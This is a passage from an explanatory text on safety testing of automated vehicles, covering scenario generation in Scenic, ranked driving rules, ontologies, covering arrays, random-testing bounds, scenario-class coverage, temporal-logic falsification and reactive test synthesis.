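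Scenic is a programming language in which one short program can describe a family of scenarios. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives an example set at a four-way junction. The program picks any such junction on the map, puts the test car on one of the roads leading into it, and gives a second car a speed of between 7 and 10 metres per second. The test car brakes when something comes within a set distance, which the program draws from a range of 10 to 20 metres. Each run draws new values, producing a new concrete scenario. Scenic has relations such as "on a lane that leads into this junction" built in, so the program can express the kind of dependency that Neurohr and colleagues noted was missing from the standard format.

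### Choosing 100 scenarios out of 3,232

Chang and colleagues also built a generator that writes Scenic programs. The user gives it a map, a manoeuvre for the test car, and a type, manoeuvre and position for each of the other road users. With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations, so the generator needs a way to choose among them.

The program describes each scenario as a short list. For example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means that the test car turns right (3), one car is ahead (A) and going straight (1), and another is in the faster lane (C) and turning left (2). The distance between two scenarios is the number of entries in which their lists differ. Since the order of the other cars doesn't matter, the program tries every order and uses the smallest distance. It then adds scenarios one at a time, each time choosing the one furthest from those already chosen.

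With two other cars and a pedestrian, each list has seven entries and 3,232 lists are feasible. After 100 scenarios had been chosen, every feasible scenario differed from at least one of them in no more than two entries. The 100 also included every manoeuvre paired with every position of the other cars.

Layouts that differ in only two entries can differ greatly in danger. A test car going straight on while a pedestrian walks along the pavement is harmless, but changing two entries so that the car turns left while the pedestrian crosses could make the scene fatal. The selection method treats all single changes as equal, so although it gives a good spread over the list of layouts, it does not guarantee that a car which passes the 100 selected would pass the other 3,132.

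The ScenicRules documentation page *Scenarios* lists 300 generated scenarios, 100 for each of three mixes of road users. It also lists 27 near-accident scenarios rebuilt from crash reports, added because the generator's ordinary manoeuvres do not include extremes such as a car ahead braking with full force.

### When the rules conflict

Encoded rules can contradict each other in a particular scene. Chang and colleagues mention a scooter rider who fell into the path of a Waymo car, which then swerved towards the oncoming lane. The car could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, so an oracle that requires both would fail the car whatever it did.

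They handle this by ranking 19 rules. Each broken rule adds 2^m to a car's error score, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In their example with four rules, the ban on collisions has a weight of 8 and the others have weights of 4, 1 and 1, so a collision alone scores worse than breaking the other three rules together.

The ranking needs to match what people consider good driving. Chang and colleagues checked theirs against a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had chosen the better of two drives. The ranking matched their choices 80.9% of the time, while a typical individual agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time. Small changes in wording affected the result. When they changed one rule to require only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, the preferred drive changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell by two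 percentage points.

Ranking runs by score also lets reviewers start with the worst ones. In simulations with two driving programs, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the program and the type of scenario. If every broken rule counted as a failure, a reviewer would have to look at most of the runs.

### An ontology for rare situations

The situations that worry engineers most are often unusual ones outside ordinary traffic. Bogdoll and colleagues built what they call a master ontology to describe these situations. It has 100 classes and 683 axioms, which are statements about how its elements connect. It covers road users, actions, triggering conditions, weather and time of day, and it classifies rare cases, from a dead camera pixel to a person who behaves unpredictably.

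Writing ontologies by hand is slow and error-prone, so Bogdoll and colleagues provide functions that a scenario designer can call to create elements such as pedestrians or fog. The software then fills in an ontology for the scenario and converts it into an OpenSCENARIO file. Their foggy-drive scenario needed 27 new elements in addition to 67 ready-made ones.

The ontology was demonstrated with ten scenarios, including a vending machine that falls onto the road and a crowd of people running in front of the car. The ideas came from published examples, videos of real traffic and brainstorming sessions. People designed eight of the scenarios, and the software produced the other two by merging existing ones. Automatic variation was left for later work. Although the ontology can describe very unusual events, in this study it mostly made individual scenarios easier to write, and people still had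 to come up with the events.

### What nobody thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that an ontology contains only what its creators thought to include. Klück and colleagues acknowledge that theirs contains moving objects but no roads or traffic infrastructure, and they warn that the failures they found might not appear once those are added. They regard their test results as correct relative to the ontology, a much weaker claim than that the brakes are safe.

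Some omissions are deliberate, because unnecessary detail makes a simulation expensive to build and slow to run. Zipfl and colleagues describe one system that leaves out the weather because it tests only a car's decisions, and another that includes pedestrians' clothes because it generates images for testing vision. It is harder to deal with omissions that happen because nobody considered a relevant concept.

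Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, point out that people who write scenarios directly have the same problem. Experts are good at naming difficult or unlikely situations, but they are unlikely to list every possible one from memory. This is a fair point about combinations, which a program can easily list more completely. But recombining existing concepts can't supply a missing one, so a program that has only cars and pedestrians will never produce a scenario with a vending machine.

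Another answer is to leave room for additions. Bogdoll and colleagues' ontology has a "Misc" class for arbitrary objects, so designers can add new ones without changing its structure. In practice, technical problems limited them to objects already in their simulator. Additions are more useful in a generated family than in a hand-written suite. The pedestrian table with 9,720 scenarios had no one pushing a bicycle. Adding such a person as a third type of pedestrian gives 14,580 scenarios, with the bicycle in every combination of speed, light and road surface. An expert would have to decide which of the 4,860 new scenarios to write. Outsiders can also inspect an ontology and notice that bicycles are missing, which is harder when the knowledge is only in someone's head.

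New concepts can come from events instead of someone's imagination. Chang and colleagues use near-accidents, while *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) rebuilds scenes from crash summaries and sketches and checks the car's behaviour against rules from California's driver handbook and vehicle code. Because the second method relies on crash records, it can fill gaps only after a crash has happened.

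The most ambitious reply is that an ontology can become complete enough. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) proposes collecting safety-relevant factors from test vehicles, studies of everyday driving and drone recordings, and adding each new one to a shared ontology. The paper assumes that the number of such factors is finite, and justifies its assumptions by comparison with human driving skills. As the ontology fills up, traffic conflicts that its factors cannot explain should become rarer, and engineers would have to keep maintaining it after the cars go into service.

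A falling number of unexplained conflicts is good evidence that the ontology includes the common factors. Checking for rare factors has the same difficulty as counting miles. If engineers examine 300 randomly chosen conflicts and can explain all of them, up to about one conflict in a hundred could still involve a factor the ontology lacks, at 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for crash-free driving.

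## Proofs about coverage of combinations and sampled scenarios

A tester who has an input model still has to choose which combinations to run. The 9,720 tests in the pedestrian table would take 54 hours, but each new parameter multiplies the total. A street scene with ten parameters and four values for each has 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At 20 seconds each, they would take one machine eight months to run.

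Many of those runs would be redundant. If braking software fails whenever the road is wet and it is dark, the other eight parameters make no difference, and any test with both conditions reveals the fault. The tester can aim to cover every pair of values, or every triple, instead of every full combination. This takes far fewer tests, because each test covers many pairs at once.

### Every pair in a few tests

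These four tests cover three parameters with two values each.

| Test | Road | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | adult |
| 2 | dry | night | child |
| 3 | wet | day | child |
| 4 | wet | night | adult |

Any two columns together contain all four combinations of their values. Testing every combination of all three columns would take eight tests. This smaller set omits four of those eight combinations, including a child on a wet road at night.

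This table is a small covering array. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give the standard definition. The array has one row per test and one column per parameter, and its strength is t if, for every choice of t columns, every possible combination of values in those columns appears in at least one row. Testers can score any suite on the same scale:

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations that appear in at least one test) / (t-way combinations that the constraints allow)

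A covering array of strength t scores 100%.

In the ten-parameter example, there are 45 ways to choose two parameters, with 16 combinations of values each, or 720 pairs in total. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters, with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 triples. Each test covers only one of the 16 combinations for any two parameters and one of the 64 for any three, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests and covering all triples takes at least 64. In general, if each parameter has v values, covering every combination of values for any t parameters takes at least v^t tests.

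Arrays of exactly those sizes exist for up to five four-valued parameters. With ten, some combinations must appear more than once. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 tests as the smallest array that covers all pairs for seven such parameters, and Colbourn and colleagues found an array of 24 tests for twelve. Ten parameters therefore need between 21 and 24 tests. For triples, consider only the tests in which the tenth parameter has its first value. They must cover every pair of values of the other nine parameters, which takes at least 21 tests. The same is true for each of the tenth parameter's four values, so the whole array needs at least 84 tests.

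If even the smallest array has too many tests to run, testers can accept approximate matches. Colbourn and colleagues also study arrays in which, for each combination, some test matches all but one of its values. For five-way combinations of six four-valued parameters, 64 tests achieve this, while exact coverage requires at least 1,024. The smaller array is poorly suited to safety testing, because the value that doesn't match may be the one that causes the crash.

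### More parameters cost little, more values cost a lot

Suppose a suite still lacks some triples. A random test contains any particular triple with probability 1/64, so on average it contains 1/64 of the missing ones. Some test must do at least as well as the average. If a program keeps adding such tests, then after n of them the number of missing triples is at most

7,680 × (63/64)^n

This falls below 1 at n = 569, so 569 tests are always enough for ten parameters. With twenty parameters there are 72,960 triples, and the same argument gives 712 tests, although the number of full combinations rises from a million to more than a trillion. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) gives the general result that, for a fixed strength t and number of values v, the size of the smallest array grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a constant of roughly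 v^t.

That constant makes the test sets large. Covering all four-way combinations takes at least 256 tests with four values per parameter, 1,296 with six and 10,000 with ten. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes ready-made arrays, and its *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists sizes for four-way coverage with six values per parameter. Five parameters take 1,628 tests, ten take 3,713, twenty take 6,015 and thirty take 7,473. Smaller arrays are possible. For six parameters, NIST's array has 2,165 tests, while Colbourn and colleagues built one with 1,656. That difference may not matter to a tester who can run a simulator overnight, but it would to one who has to stage every test on a track.

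### Building the next test

NIST's arrays come from a variant of IPOG, an algorithm that adds one parameter at a time. To cover triples in the ten-parameter example, IPOG starts with all 64 combinations of the first three parameters. It then gives each of those tests a value for the fourth parameter, choosing whichever value covers the most missing triples. It adds new tests for any triples involving the fourth parameter that are still missing, leaving the irrelevant entries blank so that later steps can use them to cover other triples. It repeats this for the fifth through tenth parameters.

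Another approach is to build one whole test at a time and make each as productive as possible. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turn this into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. Each value of each parameter gets a variable x, which is 1 if the new test uses that value and 0 if it doesn't. For each parameter, exactly one x must be 1. Each pair of values that no test has covered yet gets a variable y, with the condition

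0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2y ≤ 1

where x₁ and x₂ belong to the two values in the pair. If the test uses both values, the condition forces y to be 1. If it uses only one or neither, y has to be 0. The sum of all the y variables is therefore the number of new pairs the test covers, and the solver looks for the test that makes this sum as large as possible. Domain rules go in as extra conditions. "No left turn on a straight road", for example, becomes a condition that those two x variables can't both be 1.

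*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies this method in a testing tool for driving software. Its small example has three kinds of weather, two road shapes (straight and T-junction) and three manoeuvres (straight on, left turn and U-turn). These give 21 pairs, and banning left turns on straight roads leaves 20. The first test, driving straight on along a straight road on a sunny day, covers three pairs. The solver then generates a U-turn at a T-junction in rain, which covers three more. Nine tests can cover all 20 pairs, compared with 15 possible full combinations, a small saving because the model is so small.

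Picking the best test at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest suite overall, and even a single step can be hard. Cheng and colleagues study a weighted version of the problem, in which weights let testers demand more examples of important conditions. They prove that, for triples, deciding whether one new test can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For a camera-based detector of cars ahead, they described images by six conditions, such as weather and number of lanes. Starting from five existing images, their program specified six more, and the eleven together covered all 69 possible pairs.

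### What full coverage guarantees

Suppose a fault appears whenever a particular set of at most t parameters takes certain values, whatever the values of the other parameters. A suite with full t-way coverage contains a test with those values, so the fault appears in at least one run. This proof needs no assumption about how common the situation is on real roads. It does require that the fault fit this description and that the parameters, values, simulator and oracle be adequate, and any of these conditions can fail.

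The fault may need more than t values to trigger it. A pairwise suite of 24 tests contains at most 24 × 120 = 2,880 of the 7,680 triples in the ten-parameter example, so it omits at least 62% of them.

Combinatorial coverage can miss a fault if the tester picks the wrong values. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a real device fault that required only two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute. If the tester chose flow rates of 3, 5 and 10 litres per minute, a suite could cover every pair and never trigger the fault. Continuous quantities such as speed and distance always carry this risk, because the tester has to assume that each chosen value represents all the values near it.

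The simulator may leave out the mechanism behind a fault. ComOpT tests a car's planning and control, so a simulator can supply the correct positions of everything on the road instead of the camera's output. A test with fog and a pedestrian then counts towards coverage, but it can't reveal a camera that loses pedestrians in fog. The simulated map can also rule out some types of collision. Li and colleagues found rear and side collisions between vehicles but no head-on ones because, they explain, the part of San Francisco they simulated had no roads where the software would overtake in the oncoming lane.

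The oracle may miss unsafe behaviour that it doesn't check for. If it checks only that the car stays at least half a metre from pedestrians, it will pass a car that avoids a child by driving onto an empty pavement.

One fault can also hide another. ComOpT found, among other problems, that Baidu's Apollo failed to make simple right turns because the car did not change lanes first. A test that combines a right turn with a pedestrian in the side street would then count as covered even though the car never reached that street. Engineers need to run the suite again after they fix the first fault.

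In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) limit their argument for combinatorial testing to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They warn that it may work less well for real-time systems, which include driving software. A tester can turn some sequences into parameters, such as whether the pedestrian stops before or after the car starts to brake, but only sequences that somebody has thought of.

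ComOpT's results give an idea of how many failures can go undetected in combinations that tests have already covered. Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract scenarios chosen for pair coverage, gave each three sets of exact positions and speeds, and ran the resulting 45 tests on Apollo. The car hit something or came too close in five of them. Li and colleagues then varied the tests within the original abstract scenarios by adding vehicles timed to meet the car at a chosen point. For example, if a scenario specified light traffic, defined as three to six vehicles, the program could add two vehicles to a test that had four. Of the 273 further runs this produced, 130 had a collision or a near miss.

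The share of dangerous runs rose from 11% to 48% with no change in pair coverage. Some of the added vehicles may have made a collision hard to avoid, so the 130 runs can't be counted as 130 faults in Apollo. But they show that one or three examples of a combination are weak evidence about other scenarios with the same combination. ComOpT used coverage and targeted variation together when it won first place in a 2021 testing competition with more than 110 teams.

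### The six-factor finding

Nobody knows in advance how many values must combine to trigger a system's worst fault, so testers choose t based on experience with other software. Most of the evidence comes from NIST, where Kuhn and others counted how many conditions had to hold for each known failure to occur.

The 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues compiles data on how many conditions must combine to trigger software failures. Over 15 years of US medical device recalls, 342 involved software, and 109 of those had enough information to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109 recalls, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers also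 analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, the maximum number of conditions needed was between four and six.

Later studies covered more software and found the same result. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen a failure that needed seven factors, and NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the total at thousands of failure reports. NIST concludes from this that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive", though its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

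The finding is strong evidence that few-factor faults are common, but weaker evidence that many-factor faults are rare, because all the data come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions seldom happens, and engineers will struggle to reproduce it when it does. The 233 medical recalls without enough information could include some of these failures. The data are also biased in the other direction, because Kuhn and colleagues counted cautiously when a bug report was unclear, and some of the failures they recorded as complex may have been simpler.

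In the 2004 data, failures in finished products were easier to trigger than those in software still under development. This does not fit the argument, made in a 2019 tutorial by the Austrian research centre SBA Research, that testing should remove the easy faults and leave the complicated ones.

### Does it apply to neural networks?

The 2004 paper's closest example to an autonomous system is the Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Pairwise tests detected more than 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces. However, the Remote Agent was an expert system with rules written by people, whereas modern driving software relies heavily on neural networks that learn from examples.

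The difference matters because the six-factor pattern probably comes from the way software branches. The SBA Research tutorial compares the pattern with 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. Most of these conditions check only a few variables, and the number of variables per condition has a distribution similar to the number of factors per failure. If a fault sits behind a condition that checks altitude and flow rate, a test needs the right values for only those two variables to reach it. A neural network has no such conditions and combines thousands or millions of inputs through learned weights, so the explanation doesn't apply to it, and the pattern might not either.

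NIST's *Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data rather than written logic, and says that assuring such systems is an unsolved problem. It still recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. That fits the pattern, but in a learned system the number of factors depends as much on how the inputs are modelled as on the system itself. The crash investigators treated "white truck" as one factor, but the car's camera recorded it as a large number of pixels, and a slightly different arrangement of them might have led to a different result.

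Learned systems may also fail on a combination only some of the time. Suppose a car misses one in ten pedestrians in dark clothing on wet roads at night. A covering array of strength three may include that triple only once, and the car then has a 90% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 runs with that triple. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* gives upper bounds on the size of arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times. With λ = 29, covering the triples in the ten-parameter example takes at least 29 × 64 = 1,856 tests, which is under 0.2% of all combinations of the ten parameters but many more than 84.

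### Random tests

A tester could draw each parameter's value at random instead of using the arrays. One random test has a 63/64 chance of missing a given triple, so the probability that all 200 tests miss it is (63/64)^200, or about 4%. The table gives the average coverage of 200 random tests in the ten-parameter example.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound on tests for full coverage | Average coverage of 200 random tests |
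|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 96% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 54% |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 | 18% |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 5% |

200 random tests cover pairs as well as a covering array does, but the array needs fewer tests. The random tests miss about 330 of the 7,680 triples, and the tester can't choose which ones. Random testing is still a strong alternative when each run takes few resources, because it needs no special software and the tester can stop at any time.

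Random sampling also lets a tester put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 2,995 independent random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles driven. A covering array doesn't support this conclusion, because the program picked its tests to differ from one another rather than to be representative.

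The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a car fails whenever six of the ten parameters take particular values. If every value is equally likely, this happens in one test in 4,096, and 2,995 random tests miss it about 48% of the time. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. But if those six values describe an ordinary winter evening in the city where the car operates, they might occur in one encounter in 20, and the car would fail every time. Drawing the values from real traffic data would fix this, but rare dangers would then be rare in the tests, which is the problem that scenario testing was meant to solve.

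### Counting kinds of scenario

Coverage can also run in the opposite direction, from recorded driving back to a list of situations. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, cut recordings into segments, such as one trip through a junction, and sort each segment into a class according to its features. They define the features in temporal logic. A car counts as driving through a junction, for example, if its road is part of a junction for at least 80% of the segment. The features form a tree, so that the program considers lane changes only on roads with several lanes. Then

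scenario class coverage = (classes that occur in the recordings) / (classes that the tree allows)

Three independent yes-or-no features, such as oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian and a left turn, give eight classes, so a single segment covers 12.5% of them.

Schallau and colleagues applied this to 1,104 hours of simulated city traffic, which gave 113,767 segments. The segments' coverage of the domain depended almost entirely on which features the team counted.

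| Features in the tree | Share of classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Everything | 26% |

A company could quote any of these figures for the same set of drives. A coverage percentage means little without the list of classes, because a company can raise it by merging a few classes.

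More driving would raise the lower figures only slowly. For the tree that combines roads with other road users, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of all segments, and the other 160 observed classes made up the rest. The full tree had 3,702 classes that never occurred. Schallau and colleagues call these counterfactual scenarios, meaning situations that could have happened but didn't. Some may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of real classes.

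A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five. For instance, heavy traffic never coincided with a yield sign, because the three simulated maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. Finding such gaps is probably the best use of class coverage. The coverage percentage is arbitrary, but an engineer can use a short list of gaps to decide which map or scenario to add.

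All of this takes the list of classes as given. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues ask how much driving data engineers need before they can call the list complete in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019). They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random stickers someone must buy to complete a set. They take the known scenario types and their frequencies, add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They repeat this many times to find how many samples are enough in, say, 95% of cases. If the engineers have already collected more samples than that without finding a new type, they can stop collecting data.

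With 15 known motorway scenario types and a hypothetical one that makes up 0.1% of traffic, it takes 2,991 samples to see every type with 95% confidence. This is close to the 2,995 passes above because the other types have almost always appeared by the time the rarest one does, so the calculation reduces to waiting for one rare event. With 45 known types, the number rises only to 3,001. The frequency chosen for the hypothetical type matters far more. In one example with 50,000 samples, the engineers could rule out an unknown type with a frequency of 0.01% at 99% confidence, which takes 46,561 samples. For a frequency of 0.001%, they would need 512,982.

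Hauer and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Three of their four frequency distributions are fictional. The method assumes that samples are independent, although one stretch of driving tends to resemble the next. Nobody knows which frequency to choose for the undiscovered type. The data must also come from the whole area where the car will operate, because more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) take up this last problem in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, where they look for ways to measure whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the operating domain.

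Even a complete list of scenario types would leave open how to test each one. Hauer and colleagues explain why replaying recorded drives can fail. Suppose a recording shows a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of the software moves into the gap and gets too close to the car in front, so the test finds a fault. The next version keeps a larger distance and never changes lane in that situation. It passes, but the run no longer tests a lane change. In a later article, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs its own tests. They propose using a simulator to search within each scenario type for the versions that are hardest for that system.

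## Proofs about tests built from temporal logic

A program searching for the hardest version of a scenario must be able to compare how close passing runs came to failing. A pass-or-fail oracle gives the same result for a car that kept 40 metres from the vehicle ahead and one that kept 5.1 metres. Robustness values, which LawBreaker calculated from traffic laws written in temporal logic, distinguish the two.

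### From a rule to a number

Take the safety invariant that a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. As a formula, it reads:

always (gap ≥ 5)

The robustness value of a run is the smallest margin by which the run meets this condition:

robustness = minimum over all times t of (gap(t) − 5)

Suppose a simulator records gaps of 12, 7, 4 and 6 metres. Subtracting the required 5 metres gives 7, 2, −1 and 1. The smallest value is −1, so the run violates the rule by 1 metre. The later recovery to 6 metres makes no difference because an invariant must hold at every moment. If the third gap had been 6 metres, the smallest value would have been +1 and the run would have passed.

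*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive value as how much a run could change before breaking the rule. With a value of +1, every gap in the run could shrink by a metre and the car would still pass.

Longer formulas follow the same pattern. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

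Mixing units can distort the result. Suppose a second condition limits the car's speed, and the car has 3 metres to spare on the gap and 0.5 metres per second on the speed. The combined value is 0.5, so a search will concentrate on the speed even if the gap is the greater danger. Someone has to decide how many metres should count the same as one metre per second. The simulator also has to record often enough, or it will miss a gap that drops to 4 metres between two readings.

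### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the search for a run with a negative robustness value. For example, suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, when the front car brakes to a stop. The car behind reacts after one second and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The search can vary how hard the front car brakes.

| Braking of the front car (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Robustness value |
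|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.7 | −1.3 |

The first two tests show that harder braking lowers the value, so the program tries 9 and finds a violation. A pass-or-fail oracle would have returned two passes, which give no information about what to try next.

With many parameters, the program needs a more careful way to choose tests. A genetic algorithm, like the one in LawBreaker, mutates and recombines the tests with the lowest values. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the inputs affect the value and uses it to choose the next test. If the simulator's equations can be differentiated, the program can calculate the slope directly. At a braking rate of 8, the value falls by about 3.1 metres for each extra unit of braking, so the program can choose to increase the braking without running a second test to find the direction.

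A run with a negative value is a definite counterexample, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exists. Suppose the rear car's radar loses the front car only when the front car brakes at between 7.41 and 7.43. Tests at 7 and 8 would look normal, as would any test between them that fell outside that narrow band. Bayesian optimisation can have a convergence guarantee, but only under smoothness assumptions that may be false. For example, moving an obstacle slightly can make a car pass it on the other side, which makes the margin jump.

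Guided search also does not provide the upper limit on the failure rate that independent random tests do, because it chooses each test based on earlier results. Proving that no violation exists requires analysing the system's equations instead, and Elimelech and colleagues note that this works only for relatively simple systems or under special constraints.

### Steering simulated traffic

In *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026) use slopes to search a learned traffic model. Their tool, STRELGen, contains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data, in this case the paths of everyone in a traffic scene over the next six seconds. The network learned from a dataset with 763 hours of American driving. The same noise always produces the same traffic, so the program can calculate how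 a small change in the noise would alter the scene.

The user writes a formula for a dangerous situation, such as:

eventually (a fast vehicle is within the safe distance of a moving pedestrian or cyclist)

Because the formula describes danger, STRELGen tries to raise its robustness value. Whether someone is a pedestrian is a yes-or-no fact with no margin, so Bonin and colleagues use the type only to select which road users the formula applies to. The number then comes from their movements. The program adjusts the noise z to increase

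robustness − (λ/2) × ‖z‖²

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared noise values. Very large noise values are improbable, so the second term discourages unlikely traffic, and λ sets how strongly.

About 13.6% of the generated scenes satisfied their formula without this guidance and 100% did with it, but the algorithm ensures the 100% by restarting from new noise whenever a search fails. A more informative measure is the number of scenes in which a vehicle came within 0.9 metres of another road user. Each figure is out of 30 scenes.

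| Formula | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle near a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 5 |
| Fast vehicle behind a slow one | 5 | 19 |
| Fast car surrounded by slow cars | 0 | 7 |

Bonin and colleagues tried each formula on only one recorded scene, and they chose the three scenes from those with the most, or the most varied, road users. The traffic model controlled every vehicle, so the experiment didn't test any driving software. It shows that a formula can make generated traffic more dangerous, but a competent driver might have avoided all of these near-collisions.

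### A tree of obstacle courses

Elimelech and colleagues tested a neural network controller that steers a simulated car along a winding track. They searched for ways to place three round obstacles so that the car crashes. Their method, which they call meta-planning, grows a tree of tests, whereas most search methods treat each placement as a separate test and simulate it from the start.

Each node in the tree holds one obstacle layout and the complete run it produced. The program picks a node, usually one in which the car came close to a collision, moves one or more obstacles, and adds the result as a new node. Sometimes it picks a node in a less explored part of the tree so that the search doesn't get stuck. If the car could not see the moved obstacle during the first 40 seconds of the run, the simulator reuses those 40 seconds and runs only the rest.

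The table gives the average effort needed to find a crash, over 20 attempts with each method. The controller updates once per simulated second, so the last column is also the number of seconds simulated.

| Search method | Tests, short track | Tests, long track | Control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 156 | 14,411 |
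| Meta-planning, random choice of node | 112 | 197 | 12,673 |
| Meta-planning, most efficient version | 57 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, the most efficient version cut simulated driving time from about six hours to two, mostly by needing fewer tests. Reusing the start of earlier runs also made each test about a quarter shorter. On the short track, where crashes were easier to find, two of the simpler methods did worse than random placement.

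These results come from one controller, one lightweight simulator and three obstacles. The Bayesian optimiser ran with default settings and treated "obstacle 1" and "obstacle 2" as different variables, although swapping them changes nothing. Elimelech and colleagues recommend meta-planning as an addition to existing methods and don't claim it will always perform best.

They also don't check whether the car could have avoided each crash. Three obstacles lined up across this track always leave at least one gap wider than the car, but the car might not be able to steer into it in time.

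### Obstacles that react

A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) builds tests that a correct system can always pass. Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robot that starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach either end. The tester wants to see it visit two marked cells first, but the robot doesn't know this. A simple version has five cells:

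exit – A – start – B – exit

With no obstacles, the robot can turn right, pass through B and leave without visiting A. A permanent obstacle at the right exit doesn't force it to visit both, because it can then go left and miss B. Blocking both exits makes the task impossible.

The solution is for the tester to wait and see which cell the robot enters first. If it enters B first, the tester blocks the right exit, and the robot has to turn back, pass through A and leave on the left. If it enters A first, the tester blocks the left exit. Either way, the robot visits both cells and always has an open route to an exit.

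For larger problems, a program finds the obstacles using a graph. Each node records the robot's position and which marked cells it has visited, so "at B, having visited only B" and "at B, having visited both" are separate nodes. Each edge is a possible move, and placing an obstacle means removing an edge. The program must leave at least one route from the start to an exit, and every remaining route must go through a node where the robot has visited both cells.

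Many sets of obstacles can achieve this, but some leave the robot with almost no decisions to make. To avoid those, the program treats the graph as a network of pipes and chooses obstacles that maximize the flow from start to exit. If each edge can carry at most one unit, the maximum flow equals the largest number of routes that share no edge, which is a rough measure of the robot's freedom.

The 2022 version allowed edges to be partly removed, which made the problem easier to solve. Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024), in *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems*, report that the earlier method was slow and that even its best solution might not make the robot show the desired behaviour. They replaced it with a mixed-integer linear program, in which an edge is either removed or kept. They prove that an optimal solution has these properties:

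- Every run in which the system meets its own requirement also achieves the tester's hidden aim.
- A system that makes correct decisions can still succeed.
- The test restricts the system as little as possible.

A moving robot can do the blocking instead of obstacles. If it can't reach the right place in time, the program rules out that solution and looks for another. Graebener and colleagues prove that the final strategy blocks exactly the moves that the solution requires it to block.

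The proofs assume that the system's designers have supplied a finite model of its states and possible moves, with a known starting state. They also assume that the tester can observe the system's state during the test and block the chosen moves. The method doesn't need access to the software that makes the decisions, so the same test works for different controllers. But the proofs cover only decisions, so if a walking robot chooses the right route and then falls over, the cause is outside the model.

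Finding the best obstacles is NP-hard, though Graebener and colleagues could solve problems with thousands of integer variables. They demonstrated the tests with two four-legged robots. The hidden aims in their experiments included making a robot run low on fuel or cross difficult ground. The open-source package Floras implements the method.

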